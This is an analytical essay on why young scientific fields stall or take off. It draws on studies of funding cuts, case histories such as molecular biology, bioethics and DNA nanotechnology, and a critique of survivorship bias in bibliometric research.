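Tania Babina, Alex Xi He and colleagues (2023) studied researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow field suddenly lost at least 40% of its federal funding for reasons specific to the funding programme. Affected researchers published less, and the lost papers tended to be the more basic and better ones. They were also less likely to start high-technology companies. They produced more patents, but these were of lower quality and more often belonged to private companies. Private money replaced some of the federal money, so people carried on with somewhat different work that was harder for others to use.

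The stem-cell restrictions of 2001 are closer to a cut aimed at a young field. Researchers had first isolated human embryonic stem cells only in 1998. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines, for moral reasons unrelated to the promise of the science. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) compared American papers that built on the field's main discoveries with papers by foreign researchers, and with papers in another new area of biology without such a restriction.

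"Growing Stem Cells" (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that after the United States restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, American output in the field was 35% to 40% lower than it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then shrank. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators accounted for most of the recovery. They could most easily get private money, or work with someone abroad whose government had no objection. In 2004 California's voters also approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. The federal restriction was only partial, though, and the researchers already had a technique that worked.

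#### Losing people

Fabian Waldinger's "Bombs, Brains, and Science" (2016) compares how German and Austrian universities were affected by the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in the 1930s and by the later Allied bombing of laboratories and libraries. How many scientists or buildings a department lost had little to do with how well its research was going. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

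In 2010, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang reported on what happened to the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower, which is about what one would expect if they had lost a source of ideas.

In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 such scientists with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived. After a star's death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by about 20%, while papers by everyone else rose by about 8%. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Fewer outsiders entered subfields that were very close-knit or where the star's associates edited the journals or reviewed the grants.

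The death of a leader may let an established field change direction, but a small field may have nobody waiting to enter it. Most of Rosenblatt's competitors, for example, had left perceptron research before he died.

### The cancellations of 2025 and 2026

The largest American cut in decades began in February 2025, when the Trump administration started to cancel grants that the NIH and other agencies had already awarded. Michael Liu and colleagues counted 694 NIH grants, worth $1.81 billion, cancelled by early April. Later that year Vishal Patel, Liu and Anupam Jena found that 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded clinical trials had lost their funding by mid-August, and that more than 74,000 people had enrolled in those 383 trials.

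These numbers measure how much work stopped. The effects on discoveries and careers will take much longer to appear, since a paper often comes out years after its grant. To estimate the long-term effects, Azoulay, Matthew Clancy and colleagues identified which past grants the NIH could not have funded with a budget 40% smaller. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents that cited research from those grants. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, so this is better read as the share of drugs that the smaller budget would have put at some risk.

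The cancellations will be difficult to use as a natural experiment because officials chose many of the grants by topic, such as the health of minorities or transgender people, and few comparable projects on those topics kept their money. Court rulings have also returned some grants to researchers who had already dismissed staff. The sanctions against whole universities may be more informative. In March 2025 the government cancelled about $400 million in grants to Columbia University in a dispute over antisemitism on campus. Cancer researchers there lost grants because of their employer's dispute with the government, while similar researchers at other universities often kept theirs. Most of Columbia's funding came back after a settlement in July, so this case, like the NIH delays, will show the effect of an interruption.

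### Which fields recover

In 1966 a committee advising the US government, known as ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and most of that support soon ended. But the committee also recommended research in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The researchers' society had both subjects in its name, and in 1968 it dropped "machine translation" from its name. Some researchers stayed in computational linguistics, and translation became central to that field again decades later, when large collections of translated text made statistical methods possible.

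Most of the recoveries were helped by other funding and a nearby subject to work in. American stem-cell scientists had private and state funders, and translation researchers could move into computational linguistics. Edinburgh's AI staff had university posts. Von Foerster also had a professorship, but grants paid his staff, and if Waldinger's result applies, losing those staff did more harm than losing the equipment would have.

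Money doesn't help much if the researchers have no good next step. Machine translation revived once there was enough text and computing power, and neural networks revived once researchers could train several layers. If a funder had kept the Minos group together for ten more years, the group might have found the training method sooner, or it might have built larger machines with the same flaw. Studies of biomedical grants can't settle this, because NIH reviewers mostly support research that already has a method.

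The modern estimates probably understate how much a cut harms a young field. The laboratories Tham and colleagues studied eventually got their renewals, and the researchers Babina and colleagues studied could apply to companies. In all these studies the journals, degree programmes and professional societies continued, so a person who left could in principle be replaced by another with the same training. A field with 30 people and one funder may lose its trainees in the first year and have no department to train more. Some small AI safety groups came close to this position in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

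Cuts may do less harm to young fields whose members work in their spare time or hold jobs in other fields. The Ratio Club had no official money to lose, and the first artificial life researchers had jobs in biology or computing. A cut can't scatter people whose salaries come from elsewhere, although it can end the meetings and student places that make them a field. Whether the biomedical results apply to a small field therefore depends partly on how many of its people rely on the threatened money for their salaries, and how many of those could find another job in the subject.

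## How the stalled fields compare with fields that took off

Studies of funding cuts show what researchers lose besides money, but not what a small field needs before it can grow. The closest evidence on that comes from young fields that did grow. Molecular biology, bioethics, law and economics, and DNA nanotechnology all began with a few people and no departments of their own, but the first step in their growth was different in each.

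### Molecular biology

Weaver was a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin when the Rockefeller Foundation chose him in 1932 to direct its natural sciences programme. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, puts his budget at about $2 million a year, a large share of all the money then available for research in the United States. The foundation had mostly looked for outstanding scientists and institutions, but Weaver persuaded the trustees to choose a field first and then find the best people in it. His choice was using physicists' and chemists' methods to study living things.

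The tools came before the funding. The ultracentrifuge, for instance, spins a solution so fast that large molecules in it settle, and a paper Weaver published with a colleague in 1924 turned out to contain the machine's basic theory.

Between 1932 and 1959 Weaver's programme gave out roughly $90 million. According to FreakTakes, a blog on the history of research, about 80% of his division's budget went to this one field for some twenty years, and many key experiments in the first five years failed or barely worked. In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too young to enter. The foundation's 1938 annual report was more positive and gave the new subject sixteen pages, but the foundation was describing its own programme. The blogger was urging AI donors to copy Weaver and so had a reason to emphasise patience.

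The geneticist George Beadle later counted 18 people who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology and won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965. Fifteen of them had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Weaver's staff therefore found many of the right people before they were famous, and may have been good at spotting them. But the count leaves out everyone who got a grant in the 1930s and won nothing, and a foundation with so much of the available money would have supported some future winners whatever its judgement. Beadle wasn't neutral either, since the Rockefeller Archive Center lists his own work among the research the foundation paid for.

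Historians disagree about how much the Rockefeller Foundation's money contributed to molecular biology. Pnina Abir-Am thinks the foundation sped up the turn to molecules across the life sciences but had no direct part in the emergence of molecular biology itself, a criticism that García Deister (2011) extends in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. The money may have mattered most to people who were changing subject. Max Delbrück, a physicist who became a biologist, told Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions without the foundation's support. By the 1950s governments and companies were funding the field on a larger scale, and Weaver moved the foundation's money into agriculture.

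### Bioethics

In bioethics, outside demand came first. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that most American doctors didn't want to spend time on. Muehlhauser thinks a history by Robert Baker best explains why doctors didn't become the experts on these questions. From 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so the profession had no authoritative answer when courts, officials and hospitals needed guidance. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers had begun to work on the questions full-time, and they became the experts instead.

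Baker supports this by comparison with Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies but their professional bodies had kept their authority over medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major part. Europe's bioethicists remained second-tier authorities.

American foundations paid for experts in bioethics early on. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and in 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Early members of the institute's staff wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which gave the field four common terms: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The MedEthEx program later used the first three. Medical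 schools had never required ethics courses, so the book had no competitors when they began to.

Hospitals changed quickly too. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in 4.3% of the larger hospitals, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. The jump is so large that the two surveys may have counted different things, but a presidential commission had recently recommended such committees. From 1988, hospital accreditation required a committee or an equivalent.

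Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without them, and that they "got lucky" in how much their money changed. Baker's comparison suggests they were lucky because doctors had left a gap to fill. The same sum would probably have achieved less in the Netherlands, where there was no such gap.

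### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic theory to analyse legal rules. Suppose a $50 lamp on a staircase would remove a 1% chance of a $10,000 accident. The expected loss is $100, so the owner should buy the lamp, and a rule that makes careless owners pay for accidents gives him a reason to. Anyone who learns this kind of reasoning can try it on other areas of law.

In law and economics, the method came first, though a little money helped. Scholars at the University of Chicago developed the field in the 1940s and 1950s, and the private Volker Fund paid to bring one of its founders there. Douglas Baird, later dean of the law school, recalled that early research was "just like knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". Richard Posner would spend six weeks on family law and write articles arguing that everyone in it was completely wrong, and family law scholars would reply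 that they were only 80% wrong.

Henry Manne then taught the method to law professors and judges, who could use it. He ran economics courses of several weeks for the professors, organised a similar programme for the judges, and founded the first law-school centre for the subject. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. He also set up the Olin Fellows scheme, which paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts.

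From 1985 to 1989 the John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to build up law and economics. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt they had to keep up. The graduates didn't need a separate department, because law schools could hire them as ordinary law professors.

Conservative donors had less success with the public-interest law firms they funded in the same years, which suggests that willing funders were not enough. The first firms won few important cases. They specialised in regions instead of issues, and they depended on local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles whenever a regulation suited them. After a critical report in 1980, the donors shifted their money, and newer firms that specialised by issue did much better before the Supreme Court.

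Muehlhauser takes nearly all of this from one book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). He spent less than ten hours on the subject, but he thought the book was the most impressive of more than 50 histories he read or skimmed.

### DNA nanotechnology

DNA nanotechnology grew from one person's method. The two strands of a DNA helix stick together only where their bases pair (A with T, and C with G), so a chemist who chooses the sequences can decide which strands join. An ordinary helix is a line, so building shapes requires junctions where several helices meet. The junctions found in living cells slide along their arms because the arms have matching sequences. In 1979 the crystallographer Nadrian Seeman realised that a junction made of synthetic DNA without matching sequences would stay in place.

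In *At the Edge of Life*, Seeman describes going to a campus pub in September 1980 to think about six-armed junctions. They reminded him of the fish in M. C. Escher's woodcut *Depth*, which are arranged in regular rows in three dimensions. If each arm ended in a short loose strand that could stick to its neighbour, the junctions might assemble themselves into a crystal.

Ned Seeman recruited no graduate students in his first seven years at the State University of New York at Albany. He still got tenure, with an application he called very weak, and the National Institutes of Health paid for a machine that let him make his own DNA. In 1988 he moved to New York University, where he attracted students. The first of them built a cube of DNA about 7 nanometres wide, with a yield of about 1%.

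Other researchers came from DNA computing, a field that was running into trouble. In 1995 Seeman met a group who wanted to use DNA molecules as computers. According to The Scientist's *Coming Into the Fold*, many of them had changed direction by about 2000, having decided that DNA would never compete with electronic machines. Erik Winfree, a member of the group, worked with Seeman to make the first flat arrays of DNA. In 2006 another member, Paul Rothemund, published DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape. Designing and making a shape this way took about a week, compared with about a year for the cube.

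Seeman thought that others began to notice his field around 2000, and about ten years later he counted at least 60 laboratories working in it. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, date its establishment to 2001, partly because the US National Nanotechnology Initiative began around then. The initiative, which left out Drexler's factories, probably helped Seeman's field.

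Of the cases here, Drexler and Seeman are the closest to a matched pair. Each published a proposal in the early 1980s for building structures by design at the scale of molecules. Seeman's paper got little attention for years, so it drew no opposition. He could also test his idea one small structure at a time with existing chemistry, while Drexler needed tools that nobody had. Even so, Seeman didn't get a good three-dimensional crystal until 29 years after he had the idea in a pub.

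The field grew without much outside demand. A page from NIST, the US standards institute, still calls the technology "to some extent, a solution looking for a problem". It now has some users. US regulators have authorised a home Covid test built on DNA chemistry from the Wyss Institute, according to the institute's *Evolving How We Use DNA Through Nanotechnological Innovations*.

### The fields side by side

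This table describes each field in the years before it took off or stalled, because later conditions could be results of its success or failure. Neural networks appear twice, once before their revival and once after it. A question mark means the evidence is thin.

| Field | Several funders | Shared method | Own degrees or posts | Outside user of the results | Relations with adjacent fields | Tools available at the time |
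|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics (stalled) | Few, later mostly the Air Force | No | No | Some engineers | Split from AI | Computers scarce |
| Perceptrons, to 1969 (stalled) | Navy and Army | Yes, for one layer | No | Engineers, for single units | Symbolic AI hostile | No |
| Molecular manufacturing (stalled) | A few philanthropists (?) | No | No | None | Chemists hostile | No |
| Artificial life (stalled) | Few (?) | Not for its main question | No | A few biologists (?) | Biologists sceptical | Yes, for small simulations |
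| Machine ethics (dispersed) | Few (?) | No | No (?) | None (?) | AI ethicists critical | Not for cases in ordinary language |
| Molecular biology (grew) | One dominant | Yes | No | Medicine, mostly later (?) | Physicists and chemists joined | Yes |
| Bioethics (grew) | Several | Common principles | Research centres | Courts, hospitals, medical schools | Many doctors resentful | None needed |
| Law and economics (grew) | A few allied foundations | Yes | Not at first | Judges | Mixed (?) | Yes |
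| DNA nanotechnology (grew) | Mainly one agency (?) | Yes | No | Hardly any | Indifferent, then some joined | Partly in 1980, yes by 2000 |
| Neural networks, 1980s (grew) | Unclear (?) | Yes | No | Few (?) | Psychologists joined, symbolic AI dominant | Yes |

A field's own degrees and posts look most like an effect of success, because almost none of the fields had them before they grew. The successful fields had employers in older subjects, such as law schools and chemistry departments, but so did several of the stalled ones. Bioethics is the partial exception because its research centres came early. Artificial life has had a journal, a society and regular conferences for decades without growing much. An institutional home probably helps a field outlast its founders, which von Foerster's laboratory failed to do, but it doesn't start its growth.

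The number of funders doesn't separate the two groups either. Perceptron research stalled with two branches of the military funding it, while molecular biology took off despite depending heavily on one foundation. Relying on a single funder is dangerous if it leaves early, but Warren Weaver's program at the Rockefeller Foundation supported molecular biology for about twenty years.

Every stalled field had critics or rivals in neighbouring fields, and this column separates the stalled fields from those that took off better than the funders column does. But some fields that took off had them too. Many doctors resented bioethicists, and neural networks grew in the 1980s while symbolic AI was better funded and more fashionable. Hostile neighbours probably matter most when they control something the field can't get elsewhere. Drexler's critics included the chemists he most needed to recruit, whereas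 doctors couldn't stop judges from consulting a philosopher.

The two columns on method and tools come closest to separating the stalled fields from those that took off, though perceptrons and artificial life don't fit neatly. Perceptron researchers had a learning rule that any laboratory could use, but it worked only on one layer, and the field grew again once people could train several. In artificial life, anyone with a computer could run a simulation, but nobody could measure whether one system was more open-ended than another. So a field needs a method that works on its main question with the tools available at the time.

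This condition is partly circular, because it is much easier to recognise a method that works after it has worked. Szilard knew a lot of physics and still couldn't tell in 1948 whether a method would work. The condition is useful only if there are early signs, and sometimes there are. Seeman had a stable DNA junction by 1983 and a DNA cube by 1991, long before many others joined him. Rosenblatt's successors had no similar series of results on multilayer networks.

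Strong outside demand may make up for a weak method. Bioethics grew because hospitals and courts needed someone to consult, even though its four principles can't show which of two ethicists is right about a patient. In machine ethics, the Andersons applied some of the same principles to the same kind of case, but hospitals in the 2000s already had ethics committees, and few of them seem to have wanted a machine to do the job.

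### Two larger comparisons

With so few fields, almost any pattern could be due to chance. The two attempts to use more cases gave fairly similar results, though each has its own problems.

Snodin and Kinniment collected the histories of ten fields that aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. For each year, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as a famous advocate or a working network of researchers. They judged that eight of the fields had become self-sustaining, a median of 18 years after deliberate research began. The quickest took 5 years and the slowest, lab-grown meat, took 63. The two fields that had not become self-sustaining were Drexler's field and a programme to prevent ageing.

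When they became self-sustaining, all eight successful fields had early prototypes and were not under attack from mainstream scientists. The two unsuccessful fields met neither condition. All eight also had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure, but so did the two unsuccessful fields, for a decade or more. Famous advocates and public enthusiasm weren't necessary.

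A weakness of the comparison is that it includes only two failed fields, so a few of the 29 factors might separate them from the other eight by luck. Snodin also suspects that he and Kinniment knew about those two because they belonged to communities drawn to very ambitious ideas. If so, a prototype might be a sign that a field's goal was fairly easy. The same person also judged both the factors for each field and the year it became self-sustaining.

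The individual histories are more helpful on this point, although Snodin and Kinniment call them speculative. Research on RNA vaccines stalled in the mid-1990s because injected RNA caused dangerous inflammation in animals. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade and solved it in 2005, and commercial interest then began. Neural networks have a similar history, in which a few people stayed in the field despite a technical obstacle and the field grew after someone removed it.

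*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 fields and concludes that new methods and tools set them off. This agrees with the table, but the study covers major fields, few of which failed. Artificial life also began with a powerful new tool, the cheap computer, so new tools may be necessary for most fields but not sufficient for any.

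### The obvious methods, and luck

Muehlhauser finds that the obvious ways to build a field often work, which is more encouraging than these comparisons might suggest. His clearest example is the John A. Hartford Foundation, which from the early 1980s paid for centres, training and research to build up geriatrics, the medicine of old age, in the United States. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some of the projects disappointed, but he has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. Geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and societies when the foundation started, and the number of old people was about to rise, so this was easier than starting a field.

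Muehlhauser also warns that fields differ enormously in how much of their growth came from their builders' efforts. The American environmental movement owes one of its greatest successes to a law that its main organisations had almost no part in writing. The law's vague clause on environmental impact statements was nearly cut from the final version, and the first court rulings happened to interpret it broadly. Neoliberal economists spent decades preparing their ideas, but the economic crises of the 1970s created their opportunity, and large companies had good reasons to fund the work. Since Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because helpful histories of them existed, workshops and fellowships that led nowhere are probably underrepresented in his sample.

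Two of the fields in the table show how much a field's progress can depend on finding a workable technical method after meetings have built a research community. The small meeting on neural networks at La Jolla in 1979 and the yearly discussions that followed were the sort of events a funder might pay for. When back-propagation became widely known in 1986, the researchers who had met there could use it at once. Langton's artificial life conferences also brought together hundreds of people from 1987, but nobody has yet found an equivalent method for open-ended evolution.

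## Survivorship bias and the evidence from counts of papers

The five stalled fields in the last comparison, from cybernetics to machine ethics, have all been written about at length. Most fields that fail probably leave a much smaller record. A comparison of successes and failures can therefore still suffer from survivorship bias, because it includes only the failures that people noticed.

### An invented example

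Suppose people start 100 new fields and 10 of them succeed. Nine of the 10 successful fields held an annual conference from early on, and so did 72 of the 90 that failed. (These numbers are invented.)

A historian who studies only the successes can truthfully write that 90% of successful fields had a conference. But anyone starting a field needs to compare fields that had a conference with fields that didn't. Of the 81 fields with a conference, 9 succeeded, or 11%. Of the 19 without one, 1 succeeded, or 5%. Having a conference may have doubled the chance of success, but if just one of the nine successful fields had not had a conference, both rates would be exactly 10%.

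The historian's 90% also fits very different situations, because it doesn't depend on how many failed fields had a conference:

| Failed fields with a conference | Success rate with a conference | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 90 | 9 of 18 (50%) | 1 of 82 (1%) |
| 72 of 90 | 9 of 81 (11%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| 88 of 90 | 9 of 97 (9%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Conferences look essential in the first row and harmful in the last.

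Including only the failures that people remember can make the bias worse. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the original example, but the trait is having a famous advocate, and historians remember a failed field only if it had one. The 18 failures without an advocate are then missing from the record. The success rate for fields with an advocate is still 11%, but the rate for fields without one rises to 100%, because the only such field left is the one that succeeded. Having a famous advocate would then appear to greatly reduce a field's chance of success.

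### Which failures leave a record

A line of research can fail so early that it produces hardly any papers. Historians know about von Foerster's unfunded plan for public information systems mainly because Müller published the proposals.

Histories of a field often come from people with a stake in it. Some are survivors, like the neural network researchers Olazaran interviewed after their subject became fashionable again. Others have a grievance, like the cryonicist who described how cryobiologists shut his colleagues out. Someone who quietly changed subject in the second year has little reason to write about the field.

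Famous failures are atypical too, because they had to grow large before anyone could notice them collapse. Most failed fields probably never had 100 papers in a year. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted the papers on two of the best-known failures. Polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated ordinary water, had 20 papers in 1968, 132 in 1970 and 5 in 1974. Cold fusion had 246 in 1989, 320 in 1990 and 20 in 2001.

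Ackermann wanted to know how such failures differ from ordinary science. He took six possible signs from earlier studies and concluded that four of them set polywater and cold fusion apart:

- a few founding papers
- a rush of authors followed by an exodus
- contributions from several disciplines
- a steep rise and fall in the number of papers

However, his baseline was the average of all the journals in a large citation index, and most science grows slowly. Research on pulsars, which he also discusses, had founding papers and a burst of publication in its first two years, and it became a lasting part of astronomy. Apart from the decline, most of these signs therefore seem to show excitement about a field rather than its failure.

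Studies of successful fields have the same problem in reverse. *The Laws of the Evolution of Research Fields* (Coccia, 2018) derives three "laws" from research on the human microbiome, evolutionary robotics and astrobiology, all of which grew. One law is that three to five disciplines produce more than 80% of a field's papers. Because the sample includes no fields that died, the laws may apply equally well to them.

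Muehlhauser says he chose his cases because they resembled AI risk research and because helpful histories of them existed. The first criterion makes sense for a funder that wants lessons for one field, but the second favours fields that somebody thought worth a book. His list of candidates was already selective, because he drew it partly from *The Almanac of American Philanthropy* and from a spreadsheet linked to a page called "Philanthropy's Success Stories". A field that vanished after a foundation funded it is unlikely to appear in either. He also asked colleagues and used his own knowledge, which would add only failures that he or they had heard of.

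This weakens his suggestion that early publicity hurt cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which resembles the case of the famous advocate above. A field that failed without publicity would probably not have been on his list.

### One curve for 72 fields

The usual remedy is to select a large number of fields by a mechanical rule rather than by personal judgment. Singh and colleagues did this with the subject tags that authors choose when they post a paper on arXiv, using 1,456,403 papers posted up to 2018. They required a tag to have ten years of activity and its share of all papers to have a single peak, at least three years from either end of the data. Only 72 of the 175 tags qualified.

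They fitted each field's share to a curve that rises quickly and falls more slowly:

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

Here t is time, α is when the share peaks and β is the width of the curve. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields acceptably, but this is less impressive because the sample already excluded every field with more than one peak. A subject that stalled and later grew again, as neural networks did, would be excluded.

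Measuring time by z puts all the fields on one scale, which Singh and colleagues divided into five stages, with boundaries where 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84% of the area under the curve has passed. For a field that peaked at the start of 2000 with a β of 5 years, the creation stage would end in mid-1993, adoption at the end of 1996, the peak stage in late 2001 and early decay in late 2008, when late decay would begin. Nobody can place a growing field on this scale, because the boundaries depend on a peak that hasn't happened yet.

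| Average | Creation | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Field tags per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Field tags over an author's career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers by each author on arXiv | 55 | 27 |
| How far the author was through those papers | 8% | 60% |

Early papers also combined more distant subjects. Singh and colleagues treated two tags as close if the same papers often carried both, and measured the distance between the tags on each paper. The distance was greatest at the creation stage and had dropped to chance level by the peak. Papers from the adoption stage, before the peak, received the most citations.

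The figures about authors are doubtful because they are also subject to survivorship bias, among people instead of fields. Singh and colleagues could identify only authors who had given arXiv an ORCID, an identifier that researchers have been able to register for since 2012. Someone who wrote a founding paper in 1993 and left research in 1999 would have no ORCID. The early authors in the sample are the ones who kept publishing for decades, so it is unsurprising that they wrote many papers in many fields and that their early papers came at the start of their careers.

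The evidence on team size has a different problem. Singh and colleagues compared each stage with a random reshuffling of the same field's papers, which can't remove a trend across all of science. Teams have grown in most subjects since the 1990s, so a field's later papers would have had more authors anyway. The greater distance between subjects in early papers is more convincing because it doesn't rely on identifying authors.

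Even so, this doesn't mean that combining distant subjects, as the Macy conferences did with psychiatry, engineering and zoology, helps a field succeed. The study's 175 fields all had arXiv tags. Only arXiv's administrators can create a tag, and they consider the size of the community and how often its papers appear. In 2018, for example, they added two economics tags after a group of economists asked for them. All 175 fields had therefore passed a test of size before the study began, so the sample includes fields that grew and declined but leaves out those that failed early.

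### Networks that join up

Bettencourt and Kaiser argued that clusters of co-authors merge in the same way across fields, though at very different field sizes, with tight groups first linking up in a chain and later forming a denser web. They compared this to boiling, since water and helium boil at different temperatures but the same mathematics describes both near the boiling point. They admitted that the data for most of their fields were noisy near the point of merging. All nine fields in their 2015 sample had merged, so that study can't show whether failed fields differ.

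Bettencourt and Kaiser's earlier study, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), did include a failure. It compared cold fusion with seven successful fields, and was published in a journal, with Jasleen Kaur as a co-author, as *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009). When a field doubled in size, the number of collaboration links per author grew by about 30% in cosmological inflation, the theory of the universe's early expansion, and by 9% in research on prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease. In cold fusion it did not grow, and the field's 1,637 authors, who produced 871 papers, never formed one large connected network.

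One failure among eight fields is thin evidence, and quantum computing, another of the eight, makes the result harder to use. The field grew slightly for years before 1994 without becoming any more connected. It became connected after new algorithms gave its researchers a common set of problems. Anyone who had applied the measure in 1993 would have seen the same pattern as in cold fusion. The measure may detect that a field lacks a shared method, but it can't predict whether the field will soon find one.

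Bettencourt and Kaiser called their evidence circumstantial. They thought the joining of separate groups of coauthors into one network was probably necessary for a field's success but not sufficient. Coauthors across the whole of arXiv join up in a similar way, though arXiv covers many fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested that postdoctoral researchers link the groups, because they move every few years and write papers with each new group. If so, the measure suits recent science better than science in the 1940s, when fewer scientists took such posts.

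The boundaries of a field depend on how someone searches for it. The 2008 study found 604 papers on H5N1 influenza up to 2005, and the 2015 study found 86,885 up to 2011. The count for carbon nanotubes fell from 30,521 in the first study to 13,500 in the second, although the second covered six more years. Either the searches changed a great deal or one of the tables contains an error, so the critical size of 18 authors for H5N1 influenza deserves little trust. For cold fusion, Ackermann used a chemist's specialist bibliography and counted 1,309 publications, about 50% more than the database search found.

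Citron and Way (2018) ran a larger test in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*. They used software to sort 189,000 arXiv papers in condensed matter physics into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, with no information about who wrote them. Co-authors formed a dense network in 22 topics, a loose, tree-like network in 17, and little or no network in 9. (The three groups account for 48 of the topics.) Randomly chosen papers didn't produce the same pattern.

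Most of the 26 topics that had not fully joined up were probably not failures, which limits their use as the comparison group researchers lacked. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 660,000 papers from another database, ten topics built around experiments had large networks. Experimenters post less on arXiv, so many of the links had been missing only because the papers were missing from the arXiv data. Three other topics had so few papers that Citron and Way thought they were probably products of the software rather than real subjects. They may well be right, but a tiny failed field would look much the same.

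Citron and Way also tested the earlier studies' assumption that two people who once wrote a paper together stay linked forever. When they deleted links that nobody had renewed for two or five years, some networks took much longer to join up, some never did, and one began to break up. Because a network with permanent links can only grow, a field whose members had all left would still count as joined up, so the method can show when a field forms but not when it dissolves.

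### Topics that rise and fade

Recent studies mostly follow topics, which are smaller than fields and more numerous. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) is the most useful of these for judging a stall, because it includes topics that did not grow. Its rule, fixed before any measurement, compares the number of records on a topic just before a chosen year with the number three years after it. A topic is a "champion" if the number at least triples and reaches 100, and a failure if the number falls by 30% or more. A topic starting with 40 records is therefore a champion at 120 or more and a failure at 28 or fewer.

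Only 1.4% of topics became champions and 9.4% failed. About nine in ten were classed as neither, and the typical topic grew by 18%, so it is normal for a topic not to have taken off after three years. Failure was much more common among topics followed from 2022 (15.8%) than among those followed from 2017 (3.6%), so a decline that began after 2022 is weaker evidence that something was wrong with the topic itself.

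The study acknowledges that the rule has limits. It measures growth in the literature, so a field that is merely fashionable can count as a champion. Three years is also too short a period for some fields. Seeman's went largely unnoticed for two decades.

AI topics seem to turn over much faster. According to *Paper Espresso* (2026), they rise gradually and then lose half their prominence within a month of peaking. Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, is one of the exceptions, with a half-life of seven months. But few researchers can drop a project and publish on something else within a month, so many of these declines must come from bursts of papers ending, perhaps around conference deadlines, and not from researchers leaving the subject.

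*Paper Espresso* also sorts topics into the stages of a "hype cycle". It puts mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, on a stable plateau. This doesn't show that this AI alignment agenda is healthy, because the plateau is the category for mature topics that fit none of the other stages. A field that had stalled with its questions unanswered would also have a flat count of papers.

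Several studies look for early signs of growth by starting from topics that grew:

- *BackTrend* (2026) takes mature AI topics and works backwards to find the signals that preceded them. For seven topics it found none that held up, and it keeps them as cases where a good forecaster should decline to answer. One of them, federated reinforcement learning, had between 69 and 381 papers a year, which was too few to confirm an early rise or rule one out. An agenda with a handful of researchers will have far fewer.
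- *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) studies which older papers newer ones cite together. In all three areas it examined, separate clusters of older papers merged as the area emerged. It presents this as a pattern visible in retrospect. To use it for prediction, someone would have to check how often clusters merge and nothing follows.
- Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, identify "prescient" papers, which combined ideas in a surprising way when they appeared and look routine now. By definition these are the surprising papers that the rest of science followed. Most surprising papers may have had no followers.

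*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) faced the same difficulty with people. It studied researchers at two leading machine learning conferences during the rise of deep learning and found that those who stuck to their earlier topics had less impact. It also tried to trace a random sample of 40 people who had stopped appearing at the conferences, but matching preprints to the right people was too unreliable to do for everyone. The study can therefore describe those who stayed and lost citations, but not those who gave up or who moved to another field and did well there.

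### What the counts leave out

A field appears in the arXiv data only if it has a tag, and in the topic studies only if enough papers use a word for it. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) follows the birth, death and revival of ideas in AI research, but counts only ideas that have become "stable", to keep out noise. It therefore records no birth or death for an idea that a few people tried and dropped. Lockhart and colleagues rely on keywords that authors supply, which are sparse before 1990, so their method can't cover cybernetics or the first perceptrons.

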